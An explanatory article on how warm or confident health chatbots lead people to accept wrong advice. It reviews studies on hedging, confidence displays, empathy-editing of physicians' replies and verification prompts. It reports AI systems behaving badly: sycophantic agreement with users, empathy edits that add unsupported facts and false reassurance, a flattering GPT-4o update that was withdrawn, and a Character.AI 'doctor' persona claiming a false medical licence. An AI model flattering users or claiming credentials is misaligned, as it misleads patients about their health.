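Even with first-person hedges, people accepted about half of the wrong answers, and people without the AI did slightly better overall. That comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage because half of its answers were wrong. Companies may also have a commercial reason to avoid hedges, since first-person hedges lowered people's intention to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

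"I'm not sure" fits easily into a friendly reply, and in Kim and colleagues' study it didn't make the system seem more human. But the study didn't vary warmth. A sympathetic opening might make people take the doubt more or less seriously.

### Confidence displays and newer models

A later experiment with similar questions had less encouraging results. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Three groups also saw how uncertain the model was, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on each word.

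| Display | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Own final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy. Shading on each word made them agree with the model more, apparently whether it was right or wrong. Scores for each step reduced the share of answers for which people clicked a link to check from 56% to 32%, perhaps because a neat diagram of the argument seemed like a check in itself.

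The scores came from the model and could show high confidence when it was wrong, whereas the 2024 experiment added hedges regardless of the model's confidence. A plain sentence at the start of an answer is also harder to overlook than a shaded word. These differences may explain why the hedges helped and the displays didn't, but the two experiments also used different models and participants.

Developers can't rely on models to hedge when they should. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but about three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. People who check only when a chatbot sounds unsure will miss most of its errors. One participant in the 2024 experiment said they assumed the AI was usually correct if it "seemed confident".

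When a question left out information needed to answer it, only 5.7% of the models' attempted answers began by stating an assumption or noting the gap. Users in the Oxford trial often left out this kind of information.

### Separating care from claims

Another approach is to keep the kind sentences but leave medical claims out of them. The reply acknowledges the person's feelings, then states what the symptoms could mean, how certain that is and when to seek help. The table applies this to the warm reply about the swollen calf.

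| Part of the reply | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "I'm sorry, that sounds really uncomfortable, and it makes sense that you'd want to check." | "That sounds sore, and it makes sense that you'd want to check." |
| Finding | "The most likely cause is a strained muscle from sitting still." | "It could be a strained muscle, but pain and swelling in one calf after a flight can also be a blood clot." |
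| Certainty | None | "I can't tell which it is from a description. A clinician needs to examine the leg and may order a blood test or a scan." |
| When to seek help | "Rest the leg, massage it twice a day, and see a doctor if the swelling has not gone in two weeks." | "Please get it checked today, and don't massage it. Call an ambulance if you have chest pain, trouble breathing or cough up blood." |
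| Closing | "Be gentle with yourself, and write back any time." | "I can help you write down what to tell the doctor." |

The rewritten reply is still kind, without suggesting that the leg is fine. A developer can test for this by deleting the kind sentences and checking whether the reply still conveys the same level of danger. "It makes sense that you'd want to check" passes because it is true whether or not there is a clot, but "Try not to worry" fails because a reader will reasonably take it to mean that the risk is low.

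A chatbot can still offer reassurance when it has grounds for it. Most people whom doctors check for a clot in the leg don't have one, and saying so might calm someone on the way to hospital. But this is a medical claim, so the chatbot should put it with the finding and the instruction to go today, where a reader is less likely to take it as a reason to stay at home.

The closing line offers practical help because, in Seitz's experiments, such offers reduced a chatbot's perceived authenticity less than claims to understand or feel sorry did.

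The layout doesn't improve a model's medical judgement. A model that misdiagnoses the leg as strained could fill in every part and still tell the person to wait. A separate line for certainty at least requires the model to address how much can be determined from a message, and a list of danger signs gives the reader something to act on if the main advice is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that models can follow this kind of instruction. Shi and colleagues found that prompting GPT-4o-mini to be warm throughout lowered its accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. Their selective prompt, which reserved warmth for emotional topics, produced the best trivia score of the eight prompts they tried and a mathematics score within about a point of the minimal prompt's.

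None of the prompts eliminated sycophancy. Even with the best one, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user's stated opinion 89% of the time. The test questions were mostly matters of opinion, so a developer would need to test separately whether a health chatbot keeps its warning when the user disagrees.

Nobody appears to have tested whether readers reject wrong advice more often when a reply is laid out like this. A fair test would keep the medical content the same and change only where the comforting words appear and whether they imply a level of risk. The rewritten calf reply couldn't be used in this test because it also corrects the advice.

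### Adding warmth to a clinician's reply

A clinic can separate warmth from medical claims more strictly by having a clinician write the advice and a model edit only its tone. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues tested this in January 2026 (*From Generation to Collaboration*) on 163 messages from men who had had surgery for prostate cancer. The physicians' replies averaged just 66 words. Four models rewrote them to be more empathetic, with instructions to preserve the meaning.

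Other language models judged the edited replies more empathetic than the originals in over 90% of comparisons. These models agreed only moderately with three patients who rated a set of replies.

The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the medical facts in each version and look for losses and additions.

| Editing model | Original facts kept | Facts in the edit with no basis in the original |
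|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 14B | 78–80% | 21–25% |

Gemini checked its own edits, which may have helped its score. It was also sometimes too strict. Two researchers reviewed its findings on Llama's edits and confirmed 73% of the losses and 84% of the additions it reported. By their count, Llama still lost about 15% of the original facts, and about 18% of the facts in its edits were unsupported.

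Asking for more empathy made unsupported additions more common. When the researchers told Gemini to be "high empathic" instead of "empathic", the share of facts grounded in the physician's reply fell from 91% to 80%, and "extreme empathic" lowered it to 78%. The share of the physician's facts that Gemini kept hardly changed. Short replies are the ones a clinic would most want to make warmer, but the three weaker models added more unsupported content to them than to longer ones, apparently padding them because they were short.

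Two urologists reviewed Llama's 163 edits and found possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies in 32. In 13 of these, the model recommended follow-up that the physician hadn't. Another 11 contained assumptions or errors, four gave false reassurance or caused needless fear, and four added unnecessary advice. An unneeded appointment is a smaller problem than false reassurance, but the patient would believe both came from their doctor.

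A stricter prompt seemed to help Gemini preserve the facts when it edited physicians' answers to 14 general questions. Its edits kept 99% of the facts with the stricter prompt and 95% with the simple one, and the share of grounded facts was 93% rather than 89%. The stricter edits usually seemed less empathetic than the simple ones, but more empathetic than the physicians' originals. Fourteen questions are too few to establish that the prompt is safe.

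Replies that Gemini wrote without seeing the physician's answer contained only 39% of the facts in that answer. The rest of their content wasn't necessarily wrong, since two sound answers can contain different facts. But the researchers estimated that 91% of the patients' questions required information from medical records. A chatbot without those records can't reliably answer such questions, whatever its tone.

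Using AI to edit a clinician's reply into a warmer tone is promising because, if the warmth led patients to accept more advice, it would mostly be advice the clinician had chosen. However, Luo and colleagues didn't measure what patients accepted, and their results show that a clinician needs to reread the reply after the edit.

Human review is not a complete safeguard either. The urologists were looking for mistakes, whereas a busy doctor may approve a fluent draft after a glance. Physicians in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues sometimes gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Highlighting every medical claim the model added or removed would probably make review easier, though Luo and colleagues didn't test this.

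### Prompts to check another source

Warning people that AI makes mistakes can lower their trust without telling them what to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual one-line warning with detailed cards about the risks of language models in an experiment with 500 American adults. The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones.

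People who read the cards were no more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot than people who saw the one-line warning (3.85 against 3.97). Many wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. The cards also didn't change people's preference for chatbots over web search when they wanted emotional companionship, so warnings may have the least effect when warmth is the main reason people use a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether people accepted correct or wrong advice, so the lower trust could have led to better judgement or to underreliance.

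Including sources in the answer has worked better. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people, who relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources can also mislead, as some citations seem to have done in the dermatology study.

A search button is not enough to prevent overtrust. People in Yazan and colleagues' study had one and still accepted wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. Visiting ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy, but consulting another AI source did. This is only a correlation, and the answers were unusually hard to check by searching the web. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so someone who looked one up could easily find a page that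 repeated it.

A health chatbot could make its reminders to verify information more useful by naming the fact to check and a person who can check it. "Ask a pharmacist today whether you can take this with warfarin" is easier to follow than "verify important information".

### Asking people to judge first

Another remedy is to ask people for their own view before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people before they can simply accept an answer. The 199 participants chose which ingredients to swap to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or click to reveal it.

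Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Similarly, the option that the health workers in Rajasthan liked best was not the one that protected them.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't always keep people from changing it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered alone first, and some still changed their answers. But the study had no group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so it can't show whether answering first helped.

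A chatbot could simply ask a patient, "What were you planning to do about the leg?" If the patient intends to wait, the chatbot could then address that plan directly, but a sycophantic model might just endorse it. It would also be dangerous to wait until a person with chest pain has answered such a question before telling them to call an ambulance.

### What companies have done

At least one company has treated tone as a safety problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The following month, the company released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 physicians. Two of its seven themes are how a model responds under uncertainty and whether it refers emergencies appropriately.

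When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment and that physicians had helped shape how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician. Anthropic announced health features for Claude the same month and said Claude is designed to acknowledge uncertainty, include disclaimers that fit the context and direct people to professionals.

These aims are sensible, but they concern what the chatbot writes, and a well-phrased warning can get full marks on a benchmark even if users ignore it. To show that their wording prevents overtrust, the companies would have to publish how often users accept correct and wrong advice with and without that wording.

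### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Authorities have taken legal action over chatbots presented as doctors. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, accuses the company behind Character.AI of the unlawful practice of medicine. Character.AI lets users create chatbot characters and talk to them. One character, "Emilie", was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" and had about 45,500 user interactions by mid-April.

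According to the complaint, a state investigator told the character that he felt sad, empty and tired. It mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a number that the state says is invalid.

The case concerns false credentials, not tone. The state relies on its Medical Practice Act, which allows courts to stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was harmed, so the state doesn't have to show that the character's manner was persuasive or its advice wrong. The complaint's main argument would not apply to a warm chatbot that never claimed to be a doctor.

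Credentials still matter for overtrust, since people trust the same advice more when they think it comes from a physician. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that chatbots on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) also gave a reporter false Pennsylvania licence numbers. A state task force had been looking for such chatbots since February. California has gone further with a law, in force since January 2026, against AI systems that imply they hold a health care licence.

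The Florida pastor's private lawsuit against OpenAI is more relevant to how health advice is delivered. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT often combined inaccurate medical advice with spiritual guidance. Even in that case, a court could find the advice dangerous without deciding whether he would have rejected it if it had been worded more plainly.
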